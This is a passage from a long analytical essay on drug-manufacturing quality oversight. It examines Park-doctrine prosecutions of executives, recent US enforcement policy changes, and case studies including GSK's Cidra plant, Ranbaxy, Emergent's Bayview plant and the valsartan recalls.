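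| K-V Pharmaceutical, 2011 | 1 | Shipped oversized morphine tablets | Interference with the quality control team | $1.9 million in fines and forfeiture |
| Synthes, 2011 | 4 | Ran an unapproved trial of a bone cement | Knowledge of the trial and its dangers | Five to nine months in prison |
| Acclarent, 2016 | 2 | Marketed a sinus device for an unapproved use | Leading or joining in the marketing | Convicted by a jury; no jail |
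| Brown's Compounding Center, 2017 | 1 | Filled a prescription that a nurse practitioner had no authority to write for personal use | Personal involvement | Guilty plea |
| Indivior, 2020 | 2 | Gave a state health programme misleading data on child safety | Some awareness, but no part in sending the data | Six months in prison for the chief executive |

Only one of the 13, the chief executive of K-V, faced charges over how a company made its medicines. Seven of the others faced charges over marketing claims, four over the bone cement trial and one over the prescription. The K-V case is therefore the only precedent in 22 years for a chief executive who understaffs the quality unit. The FDA classified about 236 inspections as serious enough for official action in fiscal 2025. Even if the average since 2000 was only 100 a year, there was one prosecution over manufacturing for about every 2,200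 such inspections.

The count is approximate. Daval and colleagues could not count cases missing from the databases, or cases in which prosecutors threatened an executive with *Park* and then settled for another charge. Their list also omits Gary Osborn, who owned and ran a compounding pharmacy that sold painkillers that were too strong or too weak. Three patients died, and in 2012 he was convicted of a misdemeanor as a responsible corporate officer. Including him brings the number of cases about manufacturing quality to two. However, the law firm Ropes & Gray does not regard Acclarent as a *Park* case, because there was evidence that the two executives took part in the misconduct themselves. Food prosecutions seem to be about as rare. An advocate's tally on Marler Blog is titled *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years*. These adjustments do not change the overall picture much.

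### Purdue

The case against Purdue's three executives comes closest to the doctrine's pure form, because prosecutors did not allege that any of them knew about the false marketing. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Intensifies Pressure Against Corporate Executives in Off-Label Marketing Arena* (2007) described this as a break with practice. Until then, according to the firm, the FDA had limited the doctrine to executives who had been warned by the agency, or otherwise knew of the violations, and had done nothing. In an older statement quoted in FDLI's *7th Annual Eric M. Blumberg Memorial Lecture* (2020), the FDA similarly said it ordinarily would not recommend prosecution unless an official had become aware of possible violations and failed to correct them.

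It is harder to say whether the three were uninvolved. *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* (Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) reports that the agreed statement of facts recorded only that the executives did not agree that they had personal knowledge. That is not a finding that they lacked it. John Brownlee, the US attorney who brought the case, told a Senate committee that misdemeanors were the right charges on the evidence he had. Because the offence required no proof of knowledge, the guilty pleas also gave neither side a reason to test the question in court.

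### Synthes

Synthes, a medical device company, tested a bone cement in spinal surgery without the approval it needed for a clinical trial. Three patients died during surgery, according to Insurance Journal's *Healthcare Execs Facing 'Responsible Corporate Officer' Strict Liability* (2011), although Daval and colleagues count two deaths. Four executives pleaded guilty only to misdemeanors, without admitting that they knew of the violations.

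Prosecutors, however, alleged in the indictment that the executives knew the trials were unauthorised and knew about the risk to patients. They said the lesser charge avoided "the time, expense and risk of trial". On 21 November 2011, a court sentenced three of the executives to between five and nine months in prison, and the fourth later received a term in the same range. The judge called the wrongdoing "extreme" when sentencing one of them to nine months. On this evidence, the Synthes executives were punished for their own conduct rather than a subordinate's mistake. The doctrine let prosecutors convict people they thought had acted deliberately without having to prove that they had.

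### Indivior

Indivior made Suboxone Film, a treatment for opioid addiction. In 2011 and 2012 one of its managers gave MassHealth, the Massachusetts Medicaid programme, data that falsely suggested the film had the lowest rate of accidental exposure among children in the state. In 2020 the chief executive, Shaun Thaxter, pleaded guilty to failing to prevent or correct this. That October a judge sentenced him to six months in prison, fined him $100,000 and ordered him to forfeit $500,000. Timothy Baxter, the company's global medical director, entered a similar plea.

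Ropes & Gray note that prosecutors alleged Thaxter had some early involvement in the company's dealings with MassHealth, but no personal role in sending the data. He approved a corrective letter in 2015. Daval and colleagues add that prosecutors relied on emails among the defendants to allege some awareness of the misconduct. The two accounts are compatible, since an executive can know about a problem that somebody else caused. If prosecutors were right about the emails, the letter counts against Thaxter as much as for him, because it came about three years late and officers are legally expected to correct violations promptly. Ropes & Gray also note that unpublished evidence may have shown more direct involvement and that the plea may have been a compromise.

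### A chief executive and his quality control team

The K-V case is the most relevant to the pressure on quality units. Marc Hermelin was K-V's chief executive and controlling shareholder. The company shipped oversized morphine tablets that contained too much of the drug. Prosecutors said K-V already had a criminal conviction and a history of quality problems. They alleged that when the oversized tablets came to light, Hermelin told employees to put as little as possible in writing and tried to take over the role of his quality control team. He pleaded guilty in March 2011.

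Accounts of what Hermelin knew differ. Daval and colleagues write that the government accused him of knowingly distributing the tablets. Bentivoglio and colleagues, who cite the charging document page by page, write that it did not allege he knew the tablets were oversized when they shipped. If Bentivoglio and colleagues are right, *Park* let prosecutors charge conduct that would have been hard to charge as fraud. Hermelin allegedly ran the company in a way that made such a shipment likely, and then interfered with the people whose job was to deal with it. But no jury heard the evidence, and one plea over tablets that were visibly the wrong size shows little about how *Park* would apply to a chief executive who simply asks for one more retest.

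### Should prosecutors bring more cases?

Bentivoglio and his co-authors, then lawyers at Skadden, a firm that defends drug companies, conclude that prosecutors have mostly chosen executives who allegedly knew of the misconduct, took part in it or ignored clear signs of it. Daval and colleagues, who want more prosecutions, agree about the facts. By their count, prosecutors accused all but the three Purdue executives of complicity or personal involvement. When the government opposed the DeCosters' appeal to the Supreme Court, it argued that their sentences rested on their own blameworthy acts and that fears about innocent executives were unfounded.

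*Park* covers executives who negligently fail to supervise, whom fraud charges cannot reach because fraud requires proof of intent. Daval and colleagues think that reserving *Park* for cases where prosecutors could probably have proved intent defeats the purpose of the law, because careless supervision then goes unpunished. They also note that of the 16 largest drug company settlements involving food and drug violations between 2000 and 2015, only Purdue's led to *Park* charges against individuals. They want the president, the FDA or the Justice Department to give priority to cases of corporate negligence, and suggest that Congress write the doctrine into the statute.

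Bentivoglio and colleagues conclude the opposite, that executives should not have to depend on prosecutors' restraint. Their best example is Osborn. The government did not allege that Osborn knew of any safety violation, but still asked for prison to "send a message to responsible corporate officers". The judge did not impose a prison sentence. Bentivoglio and colleagues want published standards, notice before an indictment, a chance to present mitigating evidence and an appeal to senior officials. These changes would be modest, and a prosecutor with a strong negligence case could meet all the requirements.

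Wasserstein and Ellison (2022) argue in *No Walk in the Park*, the FDA Law Blog's reply to Daval and colleagues, that the article conflates separate rules. Anyone who personally breaks the food and drug law commits a strict-liability misdemeanor, whether or not they are an officer. Prosecutors can also add that misdemeanor to any felony charge under the same law, and so win a conviction even if the jury rejects the felony, as happened at Acclarent. Wasserstein and Ellison are right, so there are even fewer true *Park* cases than the figure of 13 suggests.

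Their main objection is fairness. They would punish a company that lacks the staff and controls to make safe products, but not individuals who were uninvolved and unaware, and they do not think the government should bring such a case "just because it can". This does not address the argument about results. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted 105 settlements involving unlawful promotion between 1991 and 2015, in which drug companies paid $11.1 billion. Daval and colleagues argue that the profits nearly always far exceeded the fines. If punishing the company doesn't work, the critics need some other way to reach the people who run it. But these settlements concern marketing, where violations can be enormously profitable, and they may be weaker evidence about manufacturing, where a drug maker that loses a plant for a year can easily lose more than it saved on quality staff.

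For years, senior officials have promised more cases. In a 2015 memo, Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates told prosecutors to assess the culpability of individuals in every corporate investigation. Courts sentenced only five of the 13 executives after the memo, and prosecutors had indicted two of those five before it.

### Executive Order 14294 and the health department's response

On 9 May 2025, however, President Trump signed Executive Order 14294, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, which calls criminal enforcement of strict-liability regulatory offences "generally disfavored". According to Sidley's *Strict Liability in the Crosshairs*, the order revives and expands a policy from the last days of his first term that President Biden had revoked in 2021. Agencies must also list every criminal regulatory offence they enforce, with its penalties and the state of mind it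 requires, and the order strongly discourages prosecution of any offence they leave off the list.

Sidley stresses that the order does not change the underlying law, and a later president could quickly revoke it. But it does change which cases officials are likely to start.

The order, as reproduced in Food Safety News' *Publisher's Platform* (2025), tells agencies to consider civil enforcement instead. In drug manufacturing, civil tools such as consent decrees fall far more heavily on the company than on its managers. If prosecutors stop charging careless executives, no milder personal penalty replaces the charge.

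The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, published its policy on criminal referrals on 24 June 2025. Reed Smith lists the four factors that its officials should consider before sending a case to the Justice Department:

- the harm or risk of harm
- what the defendant stood to gain
- whether the defendant had specialised knowledge or a licence in the industry
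- whether the defendant was generally aware that the conduct was unlawful

These factors would not have spared most of the people in the table. Only the fourth would have favoured Purdue's executives, whose company did great harm and earned large sums through false marketing. Of the two people most exposed at a drug company, the head of quality will nearly always have the specialised knowledge, while a chief executive with a large shareholding has more to gain from a shipment. The policy is also general and allows exceptions, and, as Reed Smith explains, defendants have no right to hold HHS to it.

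HHS (2026) went somewhat further in the inventory it completed on 8 May 2026, which lists 26 criminal regulatory offences across the department. Seven of the FDA's entries carry strict liability, and another seven require intent to defraud or mislead, or a previous conviction. HHS wrote that criminal enforcement should prioritise intentional, knowing or wilful misconduct, and that it would evaluate alternatives to strict liability "where appropriate". It set no date and named no offence to change. Listing the seven strict-liability offences also keeps them usable, because the order discourages prosecution only of offences that agencies omit.

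HHS's priority on knowing misconduct may matter more than the four factors. If staff follow it, they will refer for prosecution executives accused of interfering with their quality teams, as Hermelin was, but probably not those accused only of being in charge, as Osborn was.

### Changes at the Justice Department

The Justice Department has also reorganised the lawyers who bring these cases. On 2 December 2025, after dissolving the Consumer Protection Branch, it announced a Health & Safety Unit within the Criminal Division's Fraud Section, according to Duane Morris' *New DOJ Health and Safety Unit Formed to Protect Consumers* (2025). The unit's tasks include protecting the food and drug supply. In *Branching Off*, Hogan Lovells expects the unit's lawyers to handle many of the old branch's criminal matters. The Civil Division also kept authority to prosecute food and drug crimes through a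 new section, according to Mayer Brown's *DOJ Eliminates the Consumer Protection Branch* (2025).

The department has since created a Fraud Division, whose prosecutors can widen an investigation into related conduct without referring it to another part of the department. Day, Feagles and Vrestona (2026) write in *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves And What It Doesn't* that it is still unclear how the division will allocate matters that other offices would ordinarily handle. So the department can still bring a *Park* case, but the specialists who knew how to build one have scattered, and it may take some time to tell whether prosecutors in the new offices want to.

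### ExThera

A March 2026 case is an example of a prosecution that fits the new priorities. ExThera, a California company, made a device that filters pathogens from blood. In 2024 a clinic in Antigua used it on cancer patients, and at least two died. According to the Justice Department's *Former ExThera Medical Corporation Executive Admits to Concealing Patient Deaths from FDA*, the company's chief regulatory officer, Sanja Ilic, learned of the deaths and hid them from the FDA. The company had just secured $10 million and hoped for millions more in distribution agreements, and she understood that reporting the deaths could put that money at risk.

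Ilic agreed to plead guilty to a felony, failing to report the events with intent to defraud or mislead. ExThera entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend the charge while the company meets conditions. The company agreed to pay a $750,000 penalty and forfeit about $5.7 million.

The charge depends on what Ilic intended, so this is not a *Park* case. The law firm Cooley sees the case as a shift away from charging the most senior officers, sometimes under *Park*, and toward charging the employees directly responsible for the conduct. One prosecution is weak evidence of a trend, and Ilic was herself a senior officer, but a policy that favours proof of knowledge would tend to have that effect. Knowledge is easiest to prove for the person who handles safety reports or batch records, while a chief executive may have only created the pressure that led to the misconduct.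 Cooley also notes that successive administrations have kept the department's policy of prosecuting responsible individuals. The department issued its first uniform policy on corporate crime that same month, according to Kelley Drye's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

### Does the threat change behaviour?

The argument for charging executives who knew nothing of the violation is that the threat makes all executives more careful, but the evidence for this is poor. Copeland (2014), in *The Crime of Being in Charge*, expects criminal liability to deter executives better than fines on companies do, and to encourage them to monitor their staff. Ropes & Gray call *Park* charges a "potent deterrent". Both views are plausible, but neither is a measurement of deterrence, and law firms that advise executives on this risk have some reason to stress it.

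Daval and colleagues concluded that the threat of prosecution alone deters too little, if at all, because serious violations by drug companies have been so common. That inference is also weak, because known violations involve only the executives who were not deterred. Executives who hired more reviewers because a lawyer had frightened them don't appear in court records. Daval and colleagues also cite a 2011 study, whose co-authors included Avorn and Kesselheim, that found no drop in unapproved uses of the drug Neurontin after a prosecution under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. But that study concerned how a drug was used, not how executives respond to the risk of prison.

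Lawyers' advice offers a little more evidence, since companies pay for it and often follow it. After Executive Order 14294, Sidley told clients that the risk of criminal enforcement might be lower in some circumstances, but advised them to keep their quality programmes strong. Its reasons were that cutting corners or falsifying data can be evidence of intent, that more whistleblowers were going directly to the FDA and the Justice Department, and that False Claims Act cases remained a priority. None of these reasons depends on strict liability. If Sidley's advice is typical, companies would still have legal reasons to fund the quality unit without most of the *Park* threat, though those reasons apply mainly to the company rather than its executives.

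The order could in principle test whether *Park* deterred careless management. If it did, quality should slip at some plants now that the threat of prosecution has receded. But the FDA also increased its inspections, lost staff and reorganised its enforcement in the same period, so it would be very hard to attribute a change in the number of violations to any one cause.

A rare penalty may deter little even if it is harsh. Suppose a conviction would cost a chief executive $20 million in lost pay and reputation, and one serious inspection finding in 2,200 leads to a conviction. The expected cost to the executive of each finding is then about $9,000. If the board instead cut the executive's $2 million bonus by a tenth after every serious finding, each finding would cost the executive $200,000, about 22 times as much.

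People do not weigh risks that neatly. Executives fear prison more than a smaller bonus, and a vivid case such as Synthes may make the danger seem greater than it is, at least for a few years. A criminal record also carries a stigma for which no company can compensate them. But the penalty is rare partly because it is severe. Daval and colleagues suggest that some prosecutors and jurors are uncomfortable convicting people without proof of intent, and Ropes & Gray think prosecutors also fear that appeals courts will overturn such convictions. A milder penalty would raise fewer objections, so authorities could impose it more often.

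A drawback of frequent small penalties is that an executive who loses money after every bad inspection has a reason to hide problems from inspectors and to pressure the staff who record them. The delays that the FDA imposes on new products are a likely and fairly mild penalty of this kind, and they give managers a reason either to fix the plant or to make its records look better. The threat of prosecution for concealment, as at ExThera, helps steer them toward fixing the plant, so the two kinds of penalty probably work better together than either does alone.

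Prosecutors' preference for defendants who knew of the problem also weakens the argument that *Park* gives executives a reason to hear bad news early. Almost everyone in the table allegedly knew something, and HHS now treats awareness as a reason to refer a case, so an executive who avoids bad news is safer than the Supreme Court intended. A head of quality can remove that protection by describing the problem in a letter to the chief executive, who then can't plausibly claim ignorance if a bad batch ships.

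## How each model has held up under commercial pressure

A written warning to a chief executive about a bad batch helps only if someone is willing to write it and someone else acts on it. The quality unit, the QP and executive liability each depend on a different person to do this.

### Personal and shared responsibility

A QP who must personally certify each batch cannot assume that a colleague will raise a problem, and knows that an inspector will find their name in the register if they certify a doubtful one. But a manager who wants the batch shipped has to persuade only one person, and the company pays that person. The manager may not need to make a threat, because a QP who has already refused two batches this year can guess how a third refusal will be received.

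A department has more combined knowledge than any individual. It can include a microbiologist, a chemist and someone who remembers the last time a machine failed. A manager who wants a bad batch released may have to mislead all of them. The usual objection is that nobody in a department feels responsible, because everyone who notices a problem can expect someone else to report it.

How much this matters depends on how likely people are to speak up, which nobody knows. Suppose a QP who discovers a serious problem would speak up 60 percent of the time, while four people in a quality unit who make the same discovery would each speak up only 20 percent of the time because they rely on one another. The chance that at least one of the four speaks up is $1 - 0.8^4$, or about 59 percent, so the two arrangements do about equally well. If sharing the responsibility only halved each person's willingness,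 to 30 percent, the quality unit would do better, at 76 percent.

That calculation assumes the four decide independently. If they all work for a head of quality who has made clear that bad news is unwelcome, they may all stay silent, and four people are then little better than one.

Executive liability targets the manager who sets the budget and the shipping date. The main argument against it is that it may reward executives for not knowing about problems, since prosecutors have mostly charged those who allegedly knew something. It can be combined with either quality units or personal certification. The United States combines it with quality units, so American cases test the two together.

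Three of those cases are unusually well documented because two whistleblowers and a congressional investigation made internal documents public. All three are failures. There is rarely a lawsuit when a reviewer refuses a batch and the manager backs down, so the cases are much better evidence of how a quality unit yields to pressure than of how often it does.

### Cidra

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), a British drug company, made about 20 medicines for American patients at its plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico. After FDA sent the plant a warning letter in July 2002, GSK chose Cheryl Eckard, a manager in its global quality assurance department, to lead the repairs. Most of what follows comes from the *Third Amended Complaint* in her lawsuit. GSK settled, so these allegations never went to trial.

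In August 2002 the plant's quality assurance manager told Eckard and senior managers at Cidra about problems that FDA had not identified. Staff had missed the deadline on 283 investigations of manufacturing deviations, and more than 20,000 pieces of equipment urgently needed calibration. The plant had also filed at least seven reports with FDA that year after customers complained of finding the wrong tablets in a bottle. It had told FDA that these mix-ups could not have happened there, although its staff had caught nine similar ones at the plant.

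Eckard phoned GSK's vice president for quality in North America immediately after the meeting, and its senior vice president for global quality the next day. She urged them to stop all shipments from Cidra, halt production for two weeks and tell FDA about the mix-ups. According to the complaint, GSK did not do so. Eckard could not order a halt because that authority lay with the senior vice president for global quality and the vice president in charge of manufacturing.

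If Eckard is right, the company's senior quality executive was one of the two people who could have stopped the shipments and did not. Keeping quality staff independent of production would not have solved that problem.

Eckard also described a commercial motive. FDA had told GSK that it would not approve two new medicines, Avandamet for diabetes and the antibiotic Factive, until GSK had dealt with the warning letter and FDA had inspected Cidra again. FDA approved Avandamet in October 2002. Eckard alleged that Cidra then disbanded the teams correcting its faults, and that in January 2003 its managers falsely told FDA they had completed a review of past laboratory investigations. Delaying new products is probably FDA's best way to put pressure on a large company, but on Eckard's account it gave Cidra's managers a reason to look compliant until the approval came through.

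One customer complaint concerned an eight-year-old boy whose grandmother noticed that his Paxil, an antidepressant, was the correct yellow but had been pink the month before, when he had been very sick. Eckard told CBS News' *Glaxo Whistle-Blower Lawsuit* that if the pink tablets were the 25-milligram version, the boy had been taking two and a half times his prescribed dose. GSK told FDA that it was "extremely unlikely" the mix-up had happened at Cidra. According to the legal complaint, an internal investigation finished in May 2003 traced most mix-ups to drums that workers had not cleaned out properly between products.

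In April 2003 Eckard sent seven managers a detailed memo on the plant's risks, and none of them replied. Shared responsibility seems to have led each manager to leave the matter to the others, although they may instead have agreed to ignore her. GSK made her redundant the next month. She then approached the chief executive, who declined to speak to her, and the compliance department. On 27 August she phoned FDA's San Juan office and talked for two to three hours.

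GSK denies Eckard's allegations, including that it lied to FDA, and says it did not retaliate against her. It told CBS News that it had been working with FDA on the plant since 2001, before she arrived. But its subsidiary SB Pharmco agreed in October 2010 to plead guilty to a felony for selling four adulterated medicines, according to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million*. Prosecutors' charges included "longstanding problems of product mix-ups". The plea supports Eckard's description of the plant but does not settle who ignored her or why. The US attorney said her office had found no evidence that the medicines harmed patients.

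The subsidiary paid $150 million in a criminal fine and forfeiture, and GSK paid another $600 million to settle civil claims. The Justice Department announced no charges against individuals, and none of the 13 executives in the *Park* prosecutions that Daval and colleagues counted were from GSK. If Eckard's account is accurate, prosecutors could have used the *Park* doctrine to charge either of the executives who had the power to stop the shipments.

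Almost everything made at Cidra went to the United States, so no QP had to certify it. A QP could not properly have certified batches with unfinished investigations, but the US rules also required the plant to investigate. Unlike Eckard, who could only make recommendations, a QP would have had the power to refuse certification. GSK could still have replaced the QP, although in Europe it would have had to inform the authorities.

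### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy was India's largest drug maker and sold generic medicines in more than 150 countries. In *Dirty medicine* (2013), the journalist Katherine Eban reconstructed what happened at the company from more than 1,000 confidential documents and interviews with over a dozen current and former employees.

In August 2004 Rajinder Kumar, Ranbaxy's new head of research, read a World Health Organization report on a contractor that had tested the company's AIDS medicines. Results from different patients were identical, which almost never happens with real measurements. Kumar asked Dinesh Thakur, a director who managed research information, to compare the company's data with what it had told regulators in every market.

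After ten days, Thakur's team had enough for a first report to the chief executive. Of the 163 products Ranbaxy had sold in Brazil since 2000, only eight had been fully and accurately tested. Company scientists also told the team they had substituted brand-name drugs for Ranbaxy's own in the tests meant to show that the two were equivalent. Thakur told Eban that this was "common knowledge" among senior managers. A former company official whom he had interviewed disputes this and says management ordered the inquiry because it did not know.

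Ranbaxy's leaders could no longer claim ignorance of the fraud after late 2004. Fortune's *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy* (2013) reports that Kumar told the chief executive and a board subcommittee that the company had falsified data and lied to regulators. According to The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019), he said he would resign unless he got full authority to fix the problems. One director asked the chief executive whether he could not "bury the data", and nobody answered. The chief executive then asked for every copy of the presentation to be destroyed, along with the laptop on which Kumar had written it. Nobody took minutes. Kumar left soon afterwards, and Thakur left in April 2005.

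If that account is right, the meeting supports the worry that liability encourages executives to avoid learning about problems. People destroy slides when they think proof of what they knew could hurt them. The threat of punishment may have influenced Ranbaxy's leaders, but it led them to hide the evidence rather than fix the medicines.

Ranbaxy's violations continued. It later admitted that in 2005 and 2006 it had sold batches of three medicines that it had not made under CGMP, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Largest Drug Safety Settlement* (2013). It also admitted lying to FDA about its stability tests in its 2006 and 2007 annual reports. Staff are supposed to test stored samples at intervals, such as after three, six and nine months, but Ranbaxy sometimes did all the tests on the same day. It also kept samples in a refrigerator, which slows decay, instead of a chamber set to the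 required conditions. Consultants hired to audit its factories had pointed out such faults in 2003 and 2005.

A reviewer who relied on the files would have struggled to catch this. Eban reports that the company forged some of its own operating procedures and aged one document overnight in a steam room to make it look old. A QP in Europe would not necessarily have done better, because the QP checks a batch against its marketing authorisation, and a company can obtain an authorisation with invented data. Auditors did find some of the faults, but they reported to Ranbaxy, which could ignore them. An importer's QP who had commissioned the same audit would have received the findings directly and, unlike Ranbaxy's managers, would have had to decide whether to keep signing.

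FDA sent Ranbaxy two warning letters in 2008 and another in 2009, and stopped imports from several of its Indian plants in September 2008. In January 2012 Ranbaxy, its managing director and its head of global quality agreed to a consent decree. The Justice Department's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* lists terms that included an outside expert's review, the withdrawal of applications containing false data, and a separate office of data reliability. RAPS reported that the company also had to create positions responsible for all quality assurance and quality control. These positions are closer to the European idea of an identifiable responsible person than anything in section 211.22, although the decree came seven years after the board meeting.

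In May 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) lists $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million for civil claims. Eban reports that no current or former executive faced criminal charges. She also reports that in November 2011 FDA had let Ranbaxy keep its exclusive right to sell the first generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol medicine taken by millions of Americans. Ranbaxy's sales of the drug in the first six months came to $600 million, more than it later paid for the fraud, though that figure is revenue, not profit.

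### Emergent's Bayview plant

In 2020 Emergent BioSolutions agreed to make the active ingredient of AstraZeneca's and Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccines at its Bayview plant in Baltimore. The US government paid to reserve capacity there under a $628 million contract. The fullest account is the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), which staff prepared for two Democratic committee chairs. The chairs had a political reason to criticise the Trump administration, which awarded the contract, but the report is based largely on emails and on briefings that staff from both parties could attend.

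In June 2020, FDA told Emergent by letter that it did not consider the Bayview plant ready for commercial production. Sean Kirk, Emergent's head of manufacturing, forwarded the letter to the chief executive and wrote that the state of the plant's quality systems "keeps me up at night". He told another executive that saying the quality group had room to improve was "a huge understatement", and that he had been warning senior colleagues about it for a few years. In July, he told AstraZeneca that Emergent was confident in Bayview's quality systems. Emergent signed contracts worth $174 million with AstraZeneca and $482 million with Johnson & Johnson, and started making AstraZeneca's vaccine before it had corrected all the faults.

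Quality staff at Emergent's Bayview plant also knew about the risks. In September 2020 the plant's senior director of quality circulated a document containing the words "Our risk is high!" and a warning that Bayview was not mature enough in commercial manufacturing. In November an outside consultant told the company "very loudly" that some of its work did not comply with CGMP. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis could not establish whether Emergent took immediate action.

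Microbes ruined seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine at Bayview between October and November 2020, and AstraZeneca later concluded that poor cleaning was part of the cause. About a third of Bayview's commercial batches for AstraZeneca up to April 2021 were rejected or aborted. On 5 March 2021 Johnson & Johnson got an out-of-specification result on a batch of its own vaccine, and further tests showed that material from AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated it.

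The power to reject batches worked fairly well at Emergent. The company and its customers threw out hundreds of millions of doses, and FDA released about 180 million others only after testing. The failure came earlier, when Emergent started commercial production in a plant that FDA, both customers and Emergent's own managers had doubts about. A batch reviewer has little influence over that decision. The total loss reached 525 million doses, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022).

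The contracts may have made this easier. AstraZeneca paid Emergent more than $21 million for 18 aborted or rejected batches, or about $1.2 million each. The main part of AstraZeneca's order priced 80 batches at $145.8 million, or about $1.8 million each, so Emergent collected roughly two-thirds of the normal price for batches nobody could use. This reduces the pressure on reviewers to approve a batch, because rejecting it costs the company less, and it also reduces the pressure on managers to clean the plant.

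Pressure also came from the government, which wanted vaccines urgently and recommended Emergent to both companies after FDA's inspectors had already found faults. Peter Marks, who ran FDA's centre for biological products, told congressional staff that the agency had been somewhat lenient with Emergent and said "shame on us" for assuming that an experienced manufacturer would manage. A quality manager can less easily threaten a boss with the regulator when the regulator also wants the product.

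The plant's quality staff also helped to hide a possible quality problem, or at least let others hide it. On 11 February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured Bayview, employees removed yellow "hold" tags, which marked material that might have a quality problem, from two containers of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine ingredient. They put the tags back that evening. According to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, four senior people knew of the removal, three of whom worked in quality. The written objection that congressional staff found came from an outside consultant. Emergent, speaking to ABC News, denied knowingly misleading FDA or its partners.

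The senior director of quality at Emergent's Bayview plant changed twice between August 2020 and April 2021, and Emergent's head of global quality changed twice between November 2020 and October 2021. Johnson & Johnson found it difficult to build a working relationship with the site's quality head because the person in the post kept changing. Emergent had no general duty to tell FDA about these changes. If the site's quality head had been an EU Qualified Person (QP), Emergent would have had to notify the regulator of each unexpected replacement, and two notices in eight months might have prompted questions.

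The government and Emergent agreed to end the contract in November 2021. The government had paid $330 million and did not ask for it back. The committees found that senior executives had received raises and bonuses worth millions of dollars while the company was destroying vaccines. The staff mention no criminal charges, and Emergent is not among the six companies in Daval and colleagues' list of *Park* cases, which came out the same year.

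### What Europe did with Bayview's material

Some of the vaccine ingredient from Bayview was meant for Europe, where a QP had to certify each finished batch. The European Medicines Agency said in June 2021 that the contaminated batch had not been intended for the EU and that the batches already released there were unaffected. As a precaution, the supervisory authorities recommended against releasing batches made from ingredient that Bayview had produced at about the same time as the contaminated one.

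That gave European patients a second barrier, but it came mainly from the regulators. A QP in Europe who had only Bayview's documents would not have known about the hold tags. About three weeks also passed between Johnson & Johnson's first bad result and Emergent's notice to AstraZeneca and the US government, so a QP who certified a batch in that period could have followed every rule without knowing that the plant had mixed up two vaccines. Once the regulators had made their recommendation, a QP needed little courage to hold back a batch, because the company could hardly blame the QP for following it.

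### Valsartan

The valsartan recalls are a harder test of certification, because here QPs did sign for contaminated medicine. In July 2018 regulators in Europe, and soon afterwards in the United States, began recalling many brands of this blood pressure drug because the active ingredient, made by the Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai, contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The contamination began around 2012, when the company changed how it made the ingredient.

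Standard tests did not cover NDMA because nobody expected it to be there, so for about six years QPs across Europe certified affected batches. Most of the certificates were probably accurate in a narrow sense, because the batches met the specifications in their marketing authorisations, which set no limit for NDMA. Quality units in the United States approved tablets with the same ingredient for the same reason. The European Medicines Agency estimated that if 100,000 people took the most contaminated valsartan at the highest dose every day for six years, NDMA would cause about 22 extra cases of cancer over their lifetimes.

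Commercial pressure did play a part, but at the manufacturer, far from the person who signed. In a November 2018 warning letter, FDA told Zhejiang Huahai that the company had changed its process to get more product at lower cost, without properly assessing which toxic impurities might form. The company's test charts had shown an unexplained signal where NDMA was later found, and its staff had dismissed the signal as noise. Zhejiang Huahai argued that predicting the impurity would have gone beyond normal industry practice, but FDA disagreed.

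An auditor who knew some chemistry and asked about the new process might have caught the problem. This is the best argument for requiring QPs to have a scientific education and audit reports to cover the particular product. But thousands of chemists in companies and regulatory agencies could have asked the same question over those six years. Personal responsibility makes people more careful about risks they can imagine, but it does much less about a risk nobody has thought of, because fear of blame gives a QP no extra reason to test for it.

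The valsartan case also complicates the argument for relying on other people's work. Zhejiang Huahai's customers relied on its certificates, the tablet makers' QPs relied on their companies' audits, and the importers relied on all of them. Another signature at the end would not have helped, because the signer would have relied on the same records, which lacked the necessary test.

### Who paid

In the two American cases that ended in guilty pleas, the companies paid. By the time Ranbaxy paid, it belonged to the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo, which had bought it in June 2008, after the sales and false reports to which Ranbaxy pleaded guilty. The managers who had heard Kumar's presentation lost nothing through the plea.

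Both cases began under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. The argument is that a company defrauds public health programmes when it sells them medicines that are not what it claims. Eckard sued in 2004 and Thakur in 2007, and both suits took about six years to settle. Eckard received about $96 million and Thakur about $48.6 million, in each case a little over a fifth of the federal government's share.

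The law rewards an employee for going to the government, which is different from protecting one who refuses to approve a batch. Eckard lost her job before she received anything, and a reviewer cannot count on a settlement. Still, the law gave two insiders a way around managers who would not listen. Since 2019 an EU directive has required member states to protect people from retaliation when they report breaches of the law in areas such as public health and product safety, but it does not entitle them to a share of any penalty.

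Bentivoglio and other lawyers object in Law360 to using the False Claims Act to enforce GMP. They argue that reasonable people can disagree about what GMP requires, and that FDA's own tools suit most violations better than an accusation of fraud. Their argument is fair for missing signatures and late paperwork, but no reasonable reading of GMP allows a company to invent test data. The lawyers accept that Ranbaxy was an extreme case, and note that both manufacturing settlements reached by the time they wrote involved what the government called egregious and persistent violations.

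The best-documented failures are American because these suits, and the congressional investigation of Emergent, made internal emails and memos public. When a QP in Europe gives way to a manager, inspectors can read the QP's register but the public usually cannot. The lack of headlines about a European equivalent of Cidra is therefore weak evidence that QPs resist pressure better.

### Why counting recalls does not settle it

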